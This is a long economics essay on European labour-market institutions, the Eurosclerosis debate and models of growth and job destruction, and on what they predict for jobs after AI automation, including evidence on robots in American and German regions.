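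Ljungqvist and Sargent recovered the original result in *European Unemployment and Turbulence Revisited in a Matching Model* when they let layoffs and quits affect skills differently. In *Cross-phenomenon restrictions*, Baley, Ljungqvist and Sargent (2023) later traced the disagreement to how much workers gain by changing jobs. If quitting carries a risk that costs a worker 1 per cent of future earnings on average, it would deter someone who would gain half a per cent from a move, but not someone who would gain 10 per cent.

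Den Haan and colleagues had assumed that jobs differ little in productivity, so workers gained little from moving and even a tiny risk kept them in place. But under that assumption, modest layoff costs would also stop workers from quitting, and workers move between firms in large numbers even in countries where layoffs are expensive. Baley and colleagues assumed a wider spread of productivity and found that the original result reversed only if quitters faced about half the risk that laid-off workers did and both risks were high.

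That is a good reason to prefer the original result, although two of its three defenders first proposed it. The European data also support it. Blanchard (2004) notes in *Explaining European Unemployment* that unemployment rose because people stayed unemployed for longer, while the numbers entering and leaving unemployment did not increase. Ljungqvist and Sargent's revised model produces this combination.

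The reply still matters for AI, because a clerk who thinks their experience would count for less elsewhere may stay in their current job, even if this risk is too small to lower overall unemployment. That leaves fewer openings for other people.

Ljungqvist and Sargent's *Jobs and Unemployment in Macroeconomic Theory* also compared benefits with employment protection, using three quite different models of the labour market. In all three, high benefits tied to past earnings were enough to determine the outcome when turbulence rose.

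### Why the timing was a puzzle

A theory that attributes high unemployment to institutions has to explain why the same institutions once coexisted with low unemployment. Averages for 19 OECD countries in *Labor Market Institutions and Unemployment* (Baker, Glyn and colleagues, 2002) illustrate the difficulty.

| Period | Unemployment | Employment protection index | Replacement rate, first year, before tax | Benefit duration index (0 to 1) |
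|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 2.1% | 0.79 | 28.0% | 0.34 |
| 1970–74 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 34.6% | 0.37 |
| 1980–84 | 6.9% | 1.11 | 45.4% | 0.45 |
| 1990–94 | 8.8% | 1.05 | 48.5% | 0.49 |
| 1995–99 | 8.2% | 0.92 | 47.9% | 0.53 |

More than half of the tightening of employment protection had happened by the early 1970s, when unemployment had hardly changed. Protection then loosened slightly between the early 1980s and early 1990s, as unemployment kept rising. The timing fits benefits better as an explanation, since they became much more generous during the 1970s. An OECD study in 1994 suggested that unemployment responds to benefits only after 5 to 20 years. Ljungqvist and Sargent thought that the delay was a coincidence and that the economic environment had changed.

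Blanchard (2005), in *European Unemployment*, explains the first rise in unemployment through slower growth in the wage that firms could afford without cutting jobs. Technical progress allowed that wage to grow by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but only about 2 per cent a year by the late 1970s. If workers continued to get 5 per cent, labour became about 3 per cent too expensive in the first year and 6 per cent by the second. Higher oil prices reduced the affordable wage further, and in the 1980s governments and central banks raised interest rates to bring down inflation.

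These shocks alone do not explain enough either. Oil prices fell back in the 1980s, and workers had many years to get used to slower productivity growth, but unemployment stayed high. The shocks were also similar across countries with very different unemployment rates.

In the best-known example, Spain and Portugal experienced similar shocks, yet unemployment from 1989 to 1994 averaged 18.9 per cent in Spain and 5.0 per cent in Portugal, according to Nickell's *Unemployment and Labor Market Rigidities* (1997). Their dismissal laws were the second and third strictest of the 20 countries Nickell compared, so the laws as written cannot account for the gap. Unemployment benefits replaced a similar share of earnings, 70 per cent in Spain and 65 per cent in Portugal, but lasted three and a half years in Spain and less than one in Portugal. That fits the theory about benefits, though two countries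 can differ in many other ways.

### Shocks that last longer in some countries

Blanchard and Wolfers (1999), in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, combined the two explanations by proposing that institutions determine how much unemployment a shock causes and how long that unemployment lasts. They tested this on 20 OECD countries from 1960 onwards, using five-year periods.

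In words, unemployment in a country equals its usual level plus the effect of the shock, which the country's institutions make larger or smaller. One way to write this is

u(i,t) = c(i) + d(t) × [1 + b₁X₁(i) + b₂X₂(i) + …] + e(i,t).

Here u(i,t) is unemployment in country i in period t, c(i) is the country's usual level, and d(t) is a shock that hits all countries equally. Each X measures how far one institution, such as the duration of benefits, is from the average across countries. Each b measures how much that institution enlarges the shock, and e(i,t) is the part of unemployment that the equation doesn't explain.

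Suppose a shock raises unemployment by 5 percentage points in an average country. Unemployment rises by 5 × 1.4 = 7 points in a country where long benefits add 0.4 to the bracket, and by 5 × 0.6 = 3 points in one where short benefits subtract 0.4. Without a shock, d(t) is zero and the length of benefits makes no difference, which is how the equation fits the calm 1960s.

In a second version, Blanchard and Wolfers replaced the common shock with three measured ones that could differ between countries: slower technical progress, higher real interest rates and a fall in firms' demand for labour at given wages. Both versions supported the idea that shocks and institutions together could account for the general rise in unemployment and the differences between countries. Shocks alone explained the rise but not the differences, while institutions alone explained little of the change over time.

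The estimates include separate effects for benefits and employment protection. After the same bad shock, unemployment rose further and for longer in countries with long-lasting benefits, strict employment protection, or little coordination of pay bargaining by unions and employers.

Blanchard and Wolfers interpret this through wages. People who have been out of work for a long time stop competing effectively for jobs, so high unemployment no longer holds down pay and firms have less reason to hire. Long-lasting benefits can have this effect by lengthening the search for work, and strict dismissal rules can do so by reducing the number of openings, even if they also protect many people from losing their jobs.

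The equation is hard to apply to AI because one of its main shocks was a fall in productivity growth, whereas AI should raise it. The shock closest to automation was the fall in firms' demand for labour. In many European countries, labour's share of business income fell by 5 to 10 percentage points of GDP from the early 1980s. Blanchard thought the cause might be labour-saving technology or firms' greater power to set prices and wages, but he called this part of the story "still mysterious".

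### Which rules mattered?

Nickell argued that some labour-market rigidities help to sustain high unemployment, but that many others do not and may even be useful. His figures for 1989 to 1994 cover dismissal rules and benefits separately. The table shows simple averages for groups of countries at either end of each scale. It leaves out Austria, which has strict dismissal rules but no figures on how long its unemployed had been out of work.

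| Countries | Total unemployment | Out of work under a year | Out of work over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest protection (Italy, Spain, Portugal, Belgium, West Germany, France) | 9.3% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| The same group without Spain | 7.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Loosest protection (US, New Zealand, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Switzerland) | 7.8% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Benefits with no time limit (Belgium, West Germany, Ireland, UK, Australia, New Zealand) | 9.2% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
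| Benefits for a year or less (Italy, Portugal, Switzerland, Canada, US, Japan) | 5.6% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

Apart from Spain, countries with strict employment protection had similar total unemployment to countries with loose protection. But where protection was strict, fewer people were out of work for a short time and more for a long time. The theory of dismissal costs predicts this pattern, because these costs lead firms to dismiss and hire fewer people.

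Countries that paid benefits indefinitely had higher unemployment overall, mostly because more people were out of work for over a year. Higher benefits did not go with higher unemployment, which averaged 8.7 per cent in the five countries with the highest replacement rates and 10.0 per cent in the five with the lowest. Italy did not fit the pattern for benefit duration, since it had barely any unemployment benefits but a great deal of long-term unemployment.

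Help in finding work may explain why generous benefits did less harm in some countries. Sweden replaced 80 per cent of earnings, but for little more than a year, and for each unemployed person it spent the equivalent of nearly 60 per cent of national output per potential worker on such help. Spain spent less than 5 per cent and the United States 3 per cent. Only 0.4 per cent of the Swedish labour force had been out of work for more than a year.

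Because simple averages cannot separate the effects of different institutions, researchers used regressions, which estimate the effect of each institution while holding the others constant. Baker and colleagues examined the leading studies and then ran their own regressions on 20 countries, with data up to 1999. When they used different measures of the same institutions, the results of one of the best-known studies changed considerably. The estimated effects also changed from one period to another. Even the most complete set of measures explained only a small part of why unemployment changed so differently across countries over 40 years.

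Baker and colleagues also pointed out that much of the success of these regressions came from institutions that seemed to reduce unemployment, especially coordinated pay bargaining. This gives little support to the claim that Europe's problem was too much regulation. A 1999 OECD review, which they read closely, described the evidence on both benefits and employment protection as mixed.

Some of the trouble lies in the data. Howell, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Are Protective Labor Market Institutions Really at the Root of Unemployment?*, give the example of the Netherlands in the mid-1980s. Researchers had recorded its benefits as indefinite, but the main benefit lasted between six months and five years, depending on a person's work record, followed by a year at a lower rate. The unemployment figures were also unreliable. Dutch unemployment fell by either 4 or more than 9 percentage points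 between 1982 and 2003, depending on the series.

Judgement can also bias the scores. Blanchard and Wolfers themselves warned of "research Darwinism", in which researchers keep the measures that explain unemployment well and drop the others. Someone rating the strictness of Spanish dismissal law, for example, already knows that Spain has very high unemployment, and this may influence the rating.

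Howell and colleagues found that benefits, of all the institutions, had the most consistent link with unemployment. But they doubted that the effect was large, partly because studies of individuals found smaller effects than many economists had suggested. They also questioned whether benefits caused unemployment or the reverse, since governments may respond to high unemployment by making benefits more generous.

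The evidence that long-lasting benefits cause high total unemployment is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that strict dismissal rules do. But it is too fragile to predict how much unemployment a given benefit system would add after a new shock. Dismissal rules seem more likely to affect how long people stay unemployed than how many people are unemployed.

### Why European unemployment fell

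Unemployment in the 15 countries that made up the EU in 1995 fell from almost 12 per cent that year to about 8 per cent in 2007. Long-term unemployment nearly halved, and employment rose by 21 million. Boeri and Garibaldi's *Beyond Eurosclerosis*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, declared that Eurosclerosis was over. Because output had grown only moderately, the paper suggested that Europe now had "growthless job creation" instead of jobless growth.

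They first ruled out some simpler explanations for the fall in unemployment. Older people are less likely to be unemployed, but an ageing population accounted for at most a quarter of the fall. Immigration should have raised unemployment, because migrants were more likely to be out of work. Nor had large numbers of people given up looking for work.

Unemployment fell because people left it faster, even though more people were entering it. In Spain, the chance that an unemployed person would still be unemployed a year later fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1980s to under 40 per cent in the early 2000s. About two-thirds of the extra exits were into jobs, and the rest were out of the labour force.

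Boeri and Garibaldi credited reforms that European governments had made since the mid-1990s. These loosened employment protection and made benefits less generous, sometimes by enforcing existing conditions more strictly instead of changing the law. Comparing countries over time, Boeri and Garibaldi found that looser protection and lower benefits were each associated with more movement between employment, unemployment and inactivity, after controlling for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

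This is better evidence about movement in and out of jobs than about unemployment. Looser dismissal rules make it easier both to lose a job and to find one, so they can increase movement without changing the unemployment rate. The case that benefits affect unemployment is stronger, because they mainly affect how quickly people leave it. But in the averages that Baker and colleagues collected, replacement rates barely fell during the 1990s, and benefit duration was still rising.

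The account also fits some countries better than others. Dutch unemployment dropped sharply while social protection stayed high. Blanchard attributed this mainly to unions that came to believe wage restraint would create jobs, and he found that trust between unions and firms explained much of the difference between countries. Howell and colleagues concluded that changes in benefits, employment protection and union strength could explain neither the success stories nor the continuing high unemployment in the largest continental economies. Wunsch and Langenus credit Europe's recovery from the first Eurosclerosis mainly to the single market, open trade and limits on state aid.

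### From high unemployment to low mobility

By April 2026 European unemployment was close to its lowest level on record, according to Wunsch and Langenus. Schoefer argues that this happened although labour markets remained largely unreformed, unlike goods and financial markets. In his restatement of Eurosclerosis, the main symptoms are that Europeans seldom change jobs and firms seldom restructure. He thinks this may hold back wages, productivity and the adoption of new technology.

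Fuchs-Schündeln and Schoefer (2025) report in *Dynamik statt Stillstand* that between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of people in most European countries change employer each month, compared with 2.3 per cent in the United States. They also report that a fifth of European employees have been with the same employer for at least 20 years, twice the American share. In most of Europe, fewer than 12 per cent of employees are in their first year with an employer, compared with 22 per cent in the United States.

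They attribute this partly to rules that make changing jobs risky. Someone with 15 years in a job has strong protection against dismissal, and may have a company pension and pay that rises with service. A new job starts with a probation period and almost no protection. Unemployment insurance adds to the risk, because people who resign can lose some of their entitlement. So benefits may discourage employed people from changing jobs, separately from their effect on how unemployed people search for work.

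It is less certain that low mobility slows growth. Countries where more people changed jobs in the 2010s also tended to grow faster, but a growing economy creates more jobs to move to. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schoefer call for more research on cause and effect. It is also unclear whether European firms have always adjusted less. In 1997 Nickell found no evidence that firms created and destroyed jobs faster in North America than in Europe, although North American workers moved more quickly between existing jobs.

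The disagreement with Boeri and Garibaldi is partly about what counts as reform. They measured changes since the mid-1990s and acknowledged that these had produced a dual labour market, with many workers in insecure temporary jobs. Schoefer looks at the remaining rules, which strongly protect established permanent staff. Mobility could have risen a good deal among temporary workers and still be far below the American level overall.

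It is nevertheless hard to call every country "largely unreformed". Praet reports in *The outlook for reform* that most euro-area countries stepped up reform after the financial crisis. He cites studies finding that Italy's 2015 contract raised new hires by 5 per cent and that a Spanish reform helped unemployed people find work sooner.

The more important difference is about what caused high unemployment. If Boeri and Garibaldi are right, Europe removed much of the cause and should now cope better with a new shock. If Schoefer is right that the institutions are mostly still there, they cannot have caused mass unemployment by themselves. Under Blanchard and Wolfers' equation, unemployment could have fallen as the old shocks faded, even with the institutions in place, which could reconcile Schoefer's view with the earlier record. In that case, the same institutions might make the next shock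 worse.

The pandemic was a poor test of this. American firms laid off many people and later hired again, while France, Germany and Italy mostly kept people in their existing jobs through short-time work, in which the state covers part of the pay for lost hours. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schoefer consider short-time work sensible in a brief recession, when the old jobs will return, but unsuitable for a lasting change in the kinds of work firms need.

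## What the diagnosis predicts for growth and for automation

Growth can cause a lasting change in the work firms need, either by making existing jobs more valuable or by replacing some of them. The Eurosclerosis diagnosis was about output and jobs in general and rarely separated these two effects. The distinction is essential for AI because the same tool can help a clerk process more invoices and leave the firm needing fewer clerks.

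### Growth that existing jobs share

In search models, firms and workers take time to find each other, so hiring is an investment. A firm spends money now to find a worker and earns a profit until the job ends. The economist Christopher Pissarides used such a model to show why growth should encourage hiring. If productivity keeps rising in jobs that already exist, a job created today will earn more in later years, but filling it costs no more now. Economists call this the capitalisation effect.

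Firms go on opening vacancies until the cost of filling one equals what the job will earn. As Kudoh (2025) sets it out in *Technological Progress*, that means

expected cost of filling a vacancy = yearly profit ÷ (r − g + s),

where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of productivity and s is the share of jobs that end each year. Growth has the same effect on hiring as a lower interest rate.

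Suppose a job earns the firm €2,000 in its first year and the interest rate is 4 per cent. Hornstein, Krusell and Violante (2007), in *Technology–Policy Interaction in Frictional Labour-Markets*, assume that 22 per cent of American jobs and 6 per cent of European jobs end each year for reasons unrelated to technology. With no growth, the American job is worth about €7,700 and the European one €20,000. Growth of 2 per cent a year raises the value of the American job by 8 per cent, to about €8,300, and that of the European job by 25 per cent, to €25,000.

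Contrary to the diagnosis, this reasoning implies that general growth should encourage hiring more in Europe than elsewhere, because jobs last longer there. Dismissal costs offset some of the gain, since growth also raises the present value of what the firm may later have to pay to end the job.

### Growth that makes jobs obsolete

The result can reverse if only new jobs can use the new technology. *Growth and Unemployment* (Aghion and Howitt, 1994) sets the capitalisation effect against creative destruction. In its model, growth comes from new technologies that require workers to move to different jobs. Faster growth therefore ends jobs sooner, which puts more people out of work and gives firms less time to recover the cost of creating a job. The discussion-paper version adds that the overall effect depends on where the growth comes from, for example whether innovations become larger or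 more frequent.

A job becomes obsolete because wages elsewhere keep rising. The firm has to match them to keep its worker, but the job's own output does not keep up. Pissarides and Vallanti (2004), in *Productivity Growth and Employment*, derive how long this takes:

years until obsolete = ln(output ÷ lowest acceptable wage) ÷ [(1 − λ) × a].

Here a is the growth rate of technology, and λ is the share of new technology that existing jobs can use. Output is measured after equipment costs. If a worker produces 100 and would accept 80, and technology grows by 2 per cent a year, a job that can use none of the new technology lasts about 11 years. At 4 per cent growth, it lasts less than six. If existing jobs can use half of the new technology, they last about 22 years at 2 per cent growth, and if they can use all of it, they never become obsolete.

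Cost partly determines whether existing jobs can use a new technology. In the model in *Technological Progress, Job Creation and Job Destruction* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1998), firms can either update a job's equipment or destroy the job and create a new one. Faster growth lowers unemployment in the model if updating costs less than a critical amount, and raises it if updating costs more. An earlier version, *Technological progress* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1995), found that faster growth could also increase the number of jobs created and destroyed without clearly changing total employment.

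Dismissal costs should make firms more willing to retrain workers instead of replacing them. If retraining a clerk to work with AI costs €20,000, and hiring someone who already has the skills costs €8,000, a firm that can dismiss the clerk at no cost will hire the replacement. If dismissal costs €25,000, replacing the clerk costs €33,000 in total, so the firm will retrain. But this protects the clerk only if the firm still needs someone in the job.

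### Which kind of growth has been more common?

Pissarides and Vallanti tested the two effects on annual data for the United States, Japan and 12 EU countries. They measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more labour and capital. Faster growth reduced employment in the first year, probably because firms destroy jobs more quickly than they create them. Employment then rose above its original path and kept rising for a few more years.

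That is a measured job-creation lag for ordinary growth, but it covers the whole panel and does not show whether the lag was longer in Europe than in America. Matching the estimates requires existing jobs to be able to use between 96 and 100 per cent of new technology. At 96 per cent, the job in the example above would take nearly 280 years to become obsolete. The published version, *The impact of TFP growth on steady-state unemployment* (Pissarides and Vallanti, 2007), concludes that creative destruction plays no part in long-run unemployment.

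Pissarides and Vallanti point out that a new version of Microsoft Windows may need a more powerful computer, but the worker usually keeps the job and learns the new version. Firms could introduce much AI software into existing jobs in the same way. However, their result is an average for whole economies, and they acknowledge that sectors with fast technological change may see a good deal of creative destruction. The sectors most exposed to AI could be among them.

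Other evidence is less favourable to employment. In *Technology Shocks and Job Flows*, Michelacci and López-Salido separate technical progress that comes through investment in better equipment from progress that does not. Progress through equipment reduced job destruction and raised employment, while other technical progress increased both job creation and job destruction and lowered employment overall. A single figure for productivity growth could therefore hide opposite effects on jobs.

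### When technical change speeds up under European rules

Hornstein and colleagues studied how the same acceleration in technology affects economies with different institutions. In their model, a firm buys a machine and then looks for a worker to use it. The machine cannot be upgraded, so it falls further behind newer ones each year until the firm scraps it and the worker becomes unemployed.

They set up an American and a European version of this economy, each starting with 4 per cent unemployment. The European version had higher taxes on work and benefits more than six times as high. Dismissing someone cost one month's pay for each year of service in the European version and nothing in the American one. They then raised the yearly productivity growth built into new machines from 4 to 7.7 per cent, to match the faster fall in equipment prices by the 1990s.

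| Result of faster technical change | American version | European version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment | 1 percentage point | Just over 4 percentage points |
| Vacancies relative to employment | Much smaller fall than in Europe | Down 40% |
| Fall in labour's share of income | About 3 percentage points | About 3 percentage points |

The predicted rise in European unemployment was roughly half the actual rise. It came entirely from people taking longer to find work, with the average time out of work increasing from 27 weeks to almost 50.

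Unemployment rose because there were too few openings. Unlike in Ljungqvist and Sargent's model, unemployed people accepted every offer they received. Machines that lose their value sooner must earn back their cost sooner, so firms will buy fewer of them unless wages fall. Wages adjusted more easily in the American version of the model than in the European version, where high benefits and taxes kept wages up and firms created fewer jobs.

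Benefits and taxes mattered most in these results. Dismissal costs made firms keep workers longer, so fewer people became unemployed. In theory, these costs could either lengthen or shorten the time unemployed people spent looking for work. The institutions also made each other's effects much worse, so their separate effects added up to less than a third of their combined effect. Hornstein and colleagues concluded that reforming any one institution might greatly reduce the damage. If they are right, Denmark's loose dismissal rules should make its generous benefits less harmful than the same benefits would be in France.

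The result depends on workers having to pass through unemployment to reach a newer machine. In *Creative Destruction with On-the-Job Search*, Michau (2007) used a similar model without dismissal costs and allowed people to look for a better job while still employed. When only unemployed people can search, raising the growth rate by a tenth, say from 2 to 2.2 per cent, raises unemployment from 5 to about 5.8 per cent. With on-the-job search, unemployment rises only to about 5.1 per cent, because workers move directly to newer jobs before their old ones become obsolete. Michau thinks allowing on-the-job search could also greatly reduce the rise in European unemployment that Hornstein and colleagues found.

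The objection is strong, but it may apply less to Europe, where people change employers less often than in America. If fewer people move before their jobs become obsolete, more will have to look for work while unemployed.

Hornstein and colleagues also defend the assumption that firms cannot upgrade machines. In an earlier version of their model with no taxes, benefits or dismissal costs, allowing upgrades hardly changed the long-run results, because American firms fill vacancies in about a month and lose little by replacing a worker. That defence is weaker for a country where firms must also pay to dismiss the workers they replace.

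Their comparison covers only the periods before and long after the acceleration, so it cannot show how fast either economy adjusts. The short-run effects may be quite different. Michau cites work by Fabien Postel-Vinay in which a sudden rise in growth initially reduces unemployment substantially, even though creative destruction raises it in the long run. In Pissarides and Vallanti's data, employment instead fell first and rose later. The first few years of figures after AI arrives could therefore be misleading about its lasting effect.

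### What automation does to the demand for labour

In these models, a more productive firm can always sell what it makes, so they do not explain what happens when customers have all the invoices processed that they want. They also treat a job as a single activity, when AI may take over seven of a clerk's ten tasks and leave three. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from tasks instead. Their account can be written roughly as

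change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + effect of new tasks.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and so expands output. New tasks, such as checking AI's work or selling a service that used to be too expensive to offer, also add to demand for labour.

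The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. Suppose ten clerks cost a firm €400,000 a year, and AI can do the work of four of them. If the AI costs €150,000, the firm's total cost falls by only 2.5 per cent, which leaves little room to cut prices and attract customers. If it costs €20,000, the total falls by 35 per cent. The AI replaces four clerks in both cases, but only the cheaper AI is likely to bring in much new business.

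Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. The United States had loose dismissal rules throughout that period. A country can therefore create fewer jobs after automation even without the institutions blamed in the Eurosclerosis diagnosis.

### A sector with 1,000 jobs

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25 per cent in a sector that employs 1,000 people. The sector could produce its old output with 800 of them. Each unit needs a fifth less labour, so prices fall by 20 per cent and customers buy more.

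How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, the rise in sales exactly makes up for the labour saved. In general,

final jobs = 1,000 × 1.25^(elasticity − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs needed for the old output | Jobs added by higher sales | Final jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 94 | 894 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
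| 1.5 | 800 | 318 | 1,118 |

Employment moves to its final level gradually. Suppose a flexible economy closes half of the remaining gap each year and a rigid one closes a quarter.

| Sector and economy | After two years | After five years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, flexible | 921 | 898 | 894 |
| Shrinking, rigid | 954 | 919 | 894 |
| Growing, flexible | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,118 |
| Growing, rigid | 1,052 | 1,090 | 1,118 |

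Rigidity slows the change in both sectors, but demand determines whether jobs rise or fall. After two years, the rigid economy has 33 more jobs than the flexible economy in the shrinking sector and 37 fewer in the growing sector. Someone who looked only at the shrinking sector might conclude that strict rules had saved jobs, when the rules had only delayed the losses.

The example assumes that labour is the only cost, that wages stay fixed and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If firms passed on only half of the saving, the growing sector would instead shrink to 937 jobs, even with an elasticity of 1.5. The same would happen if labour made up only half of the sector's costs and its other costs did not change. In the example, both economies also end up with the same number of jobs, whereas Hornstein and colleagues found that institutions could reduce employment permanently.

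The adjustment speeds are also assumptions, and dismissal law may explain less of the difference than they imply. If 6 per cent of workers leave voluntarily each year, the shrinking sector could lose 60 jobs in the first year without dismissing anyone, which is more than the 53 lost even in the flexible economy. Dismissal costs should matter more when AI removes jobs faster than people leave, or when the people who leave are not the ones whose work AI has taken over. Otherwise, firms can shrink by not replacing people, and new applicants bear most of the loss.

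New jobs may also appear in other sectors. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about 11 per cent less on the sector's products. If they spend the savings on other things whose only cost is labour at the same wage, the money pays for 106 jobs in other sectors, exactly as many as were lost.

Unemployment then depends on whether new jobs appear as quickly as old ones disappear. If dismissal costs slow both changes to a quarter of the gap each year, the old sector has lost 46 jobs after two years and other sectors have gained 46. If the old sector sheds jobs at the flexible rate but long benefits slow hiring elsewhere to the rigid rate, the old sector has lost 79 jobs and other sectors have gained only 46, leaving 33 people without work. A country with easy dismissal and long benefits could therefore have more unemployment for a while than one with strict dismissal rules. Denmark's active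 help in finding work is meant to prevent this.

### Adoption, shedding and creation

The delay between a new technology and the jobs that follow has three stages: firms adopt the technology, they shed the labour they no longer need, and new jobs appear in the same sector or elsewhere. These stages can overlap, since a firm may hire for new work before it has finished cutting old jobs.

Slow adoption of AI can be mistaken for slow job creation. Suppose firms in one country adopt AI a year after it becomes available, and firms in another take three years. If new jobs follow one year after adoption in both, they appear after two years in the first country and four in the second. Rules that slow hiring cannot explain this difference, because the lag between adoption and job creation is the same in both countries.

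Dismissal costs could either slow or speed up the adoption of AI. AI that costs €10,000 a year and does the work of a €40,000 clerk saves €30,000, but only if the firm can end the clerk's job or find the clerk other useful work. A firm that has to keep the clerk with nothing else to do would spend another €10,000. But when a clerk leaves, the firm can buy the AI instead of recruiting, which also avoids the risk of paying for a dismissal later. So strict rules should discourage firms from automating the work of their present staff but encourage them to automate vacancies. Giersch's argument that rigid labour markets drive firms to automate fits vacancies better.

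Slow adoption can also be harmful in itself. *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction* (1994) argues that badly functioning labour markets generally lead to technological "sclerosis", in which firms replace old methods too slowly. According to the paper, subsidising production may reduce unemployment but worsen sclerosis by helping to keep old methods in use.

Benefits do not directly affect a firm's decision to adopt AI, though they may encourage adoption by raising wages. They should also make firms shed labour slightly sooner. In the model of Hornstein and colleagues, higher benefits reduce the age at which a firm scraps its machine, because the worker's pay overtakes the revenue from the machine sooner. Dismissal costs raise that age.

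Each firm in these models employs one person, a feature that *Embodied technological progress, heterogeneous multiworker firms, and unemployment* points out in the seminal work on growth and job search. A real firm with 30 clerks can move some of them to other tasks, so it may respond less to either institution.

| Stage | Dismissal costs predict | Finding against this | Benefits predict | Finding against this |
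|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Less use of AI for work that present staff do, and more use of it in place of recruits | Similar firms use AI for both purposes equally under strict and loose rules | No direct effect; perhaps faster adoption through higher wages | Similar firms adopt AI later where benefits are more generous |
| Shedding | Fewer dismissals, with more jobs ending when people leave | Dismissals rise just as much under strict rules after firms adopt AI | Slightly earlier job losses | Similar jobs last at least as long where benefits are more generous |
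| Creation | Fewer permanent hires, especially while firms are unsure what AI will do | Permanent hiring for similar work grows as fast under strict rules | Longer searches by people who receive benefits, and fewer vacancies | People with long-lasting benefits find work as fast as similar people with short ones, and firms open as many vacancies |

A fair test has to compare firms or jobs that AI affects to the same degree and hold the other institution constant. Fewer dismissals in Germany than in the United States would be weak evidence of an institution's effect if German firms had hardly begun to use AI. Total employment is an especially poor test of dismissal costs, because these costs reduce both hiring and dismissals.

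If AI makes it harder for graduates to find a first job, dismissal costs are a more plausible institutional cause than benefits, which graduates often cannot claim. If dismissal costs are the cause, graduates should fare worse in countries with strict dismissal rules than in those with loose ones. An equal fall in graduate hiring in both would suggest instead that firms need fewer beginners.

### Where the diagnosis is silent

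The diagnosis assumes that there are jobs for firms to create. It does not predict whether AI will lead to new tasks, how much more customers will buy when prices fall, or whether the people who lose their jobs will be able to do the new ones. In the sector example, these factors determine whether there are eventually 894 jobs or 1,118, and how many appear elsewhere.

Strict dismissal rules may indirectly explain some of the shortage of new tasks, because a firm that fears being unable to dismiss people may not try a new service. But if new tasks are equally scarce in countries with loose and strict rules, labour-market rigidity cannot be the main reason. Making dismissal easier would then speed up the loss of old jobs without bringing many new ones.

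## How employment adjusted to robots and computers

Industrial robots spread through the rich countries from the early 1990s, when German dismissal rules were much stricter than American ones. The best-known studies of the two countries found that German regions had less trouble than American ones replacing the factory jobs that robots took over. German regions should have had more trouble if rigid labour markets delay the jobs that follow automation.

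### Robots in American and German regions

Robot makers report their sales by country and industry, not by town, so researchers predict each region's robots from its mix of industries. Suppose half of a region's jobs are in car making and half in food processing. If car makers nationwide added 100 robots per thousand workers and food processors added two, the region's predicted exposure is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 = 51 robots per thousand workers.

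Researchers compare employment growth in regions more and less exposed to robots. An industry may buy robots because its sales are booming, which would make it look as if robots create jobs. To reduce this problem, researchers use only the part of robot growth that also appears in the same industries abroad.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied this method to American commuting zones, which are local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with a job by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77 per cent. Construction, shops and personal services lost jobs as well as factories, probably because people with less income spend less locally. Other areas gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national loss at 3.3 jobs per robot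 after allowing for these gains in a model of trade between areas.

The average German region added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, compared with about one in the United States between 1993 and 2007. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records to study 402 German regions.

| Effect of more robots | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
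|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs per robot | Clear losses | −1.7 |
| Jobs outside manufacturing per robot | Losses in construction, shops and personal services | +2.0 |
| All local jobs per robot | About −6 | +0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Local wages, per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04%, not distinguishable from zero |

The German results are not very precise. Dauth and colleagues calculated the margin of error in two ways, and by the more cautious method, neither the manufacturing job losses nor the gains elsewhere differ reliably from zero. Their estimates for total employment are still precise enough to make a local loss of six jobs per robot unlikely.

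Both studies compare places within one country, so they miss anything that affected all regions equally. The German result means that regions with many robots did about as well as regions with few, which is a weaker claim than that robots did not reduce employment in Germany.

### Who lost the German factory jobs?

Dismissal costs should lead firms to keep their current staff and hire fewer new people. Dauth and colleagues could check this because their records follow individual workers. The table shows where the manufacturing workers of 2014 had been in 1994, and how each group changed with one more robot per thousand workers. The figures are per 1,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994. The last two columns split the regions by the share of workers in a union in 1993.

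| Situation in 1994 | All regions | Strong unions | Weak unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same plant | +1.7 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| In another local manufacturing plant | −2.5 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −2.5 | −1.3 | −4.2 |
| Working locally outside manufacturing | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Working in another region | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Out of work | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | −4.7 | −2.6 | −7.5 |

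Across all regions, the pattern fits the theory of dismissal costs well. Robots made established workers more likely to stay with their employer, but less likely to move to another local factory. People who entered the labour market after 1994 accounted for just over half of the fall in manufacturing employment, but they also took nearly four-fifths of the extra jobs outside manufacturing. Many people who would once have started in a factory started in services instead.

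About three-quarters of the additional workers who stayed in their plant had changed occupations. Their new occupations usually paid better and involved less routine work. These workers resemble the clerk whom a firm moves to other tasks because dismissal is expensive, although a growing firm might reassign workers even without dismissal costs.

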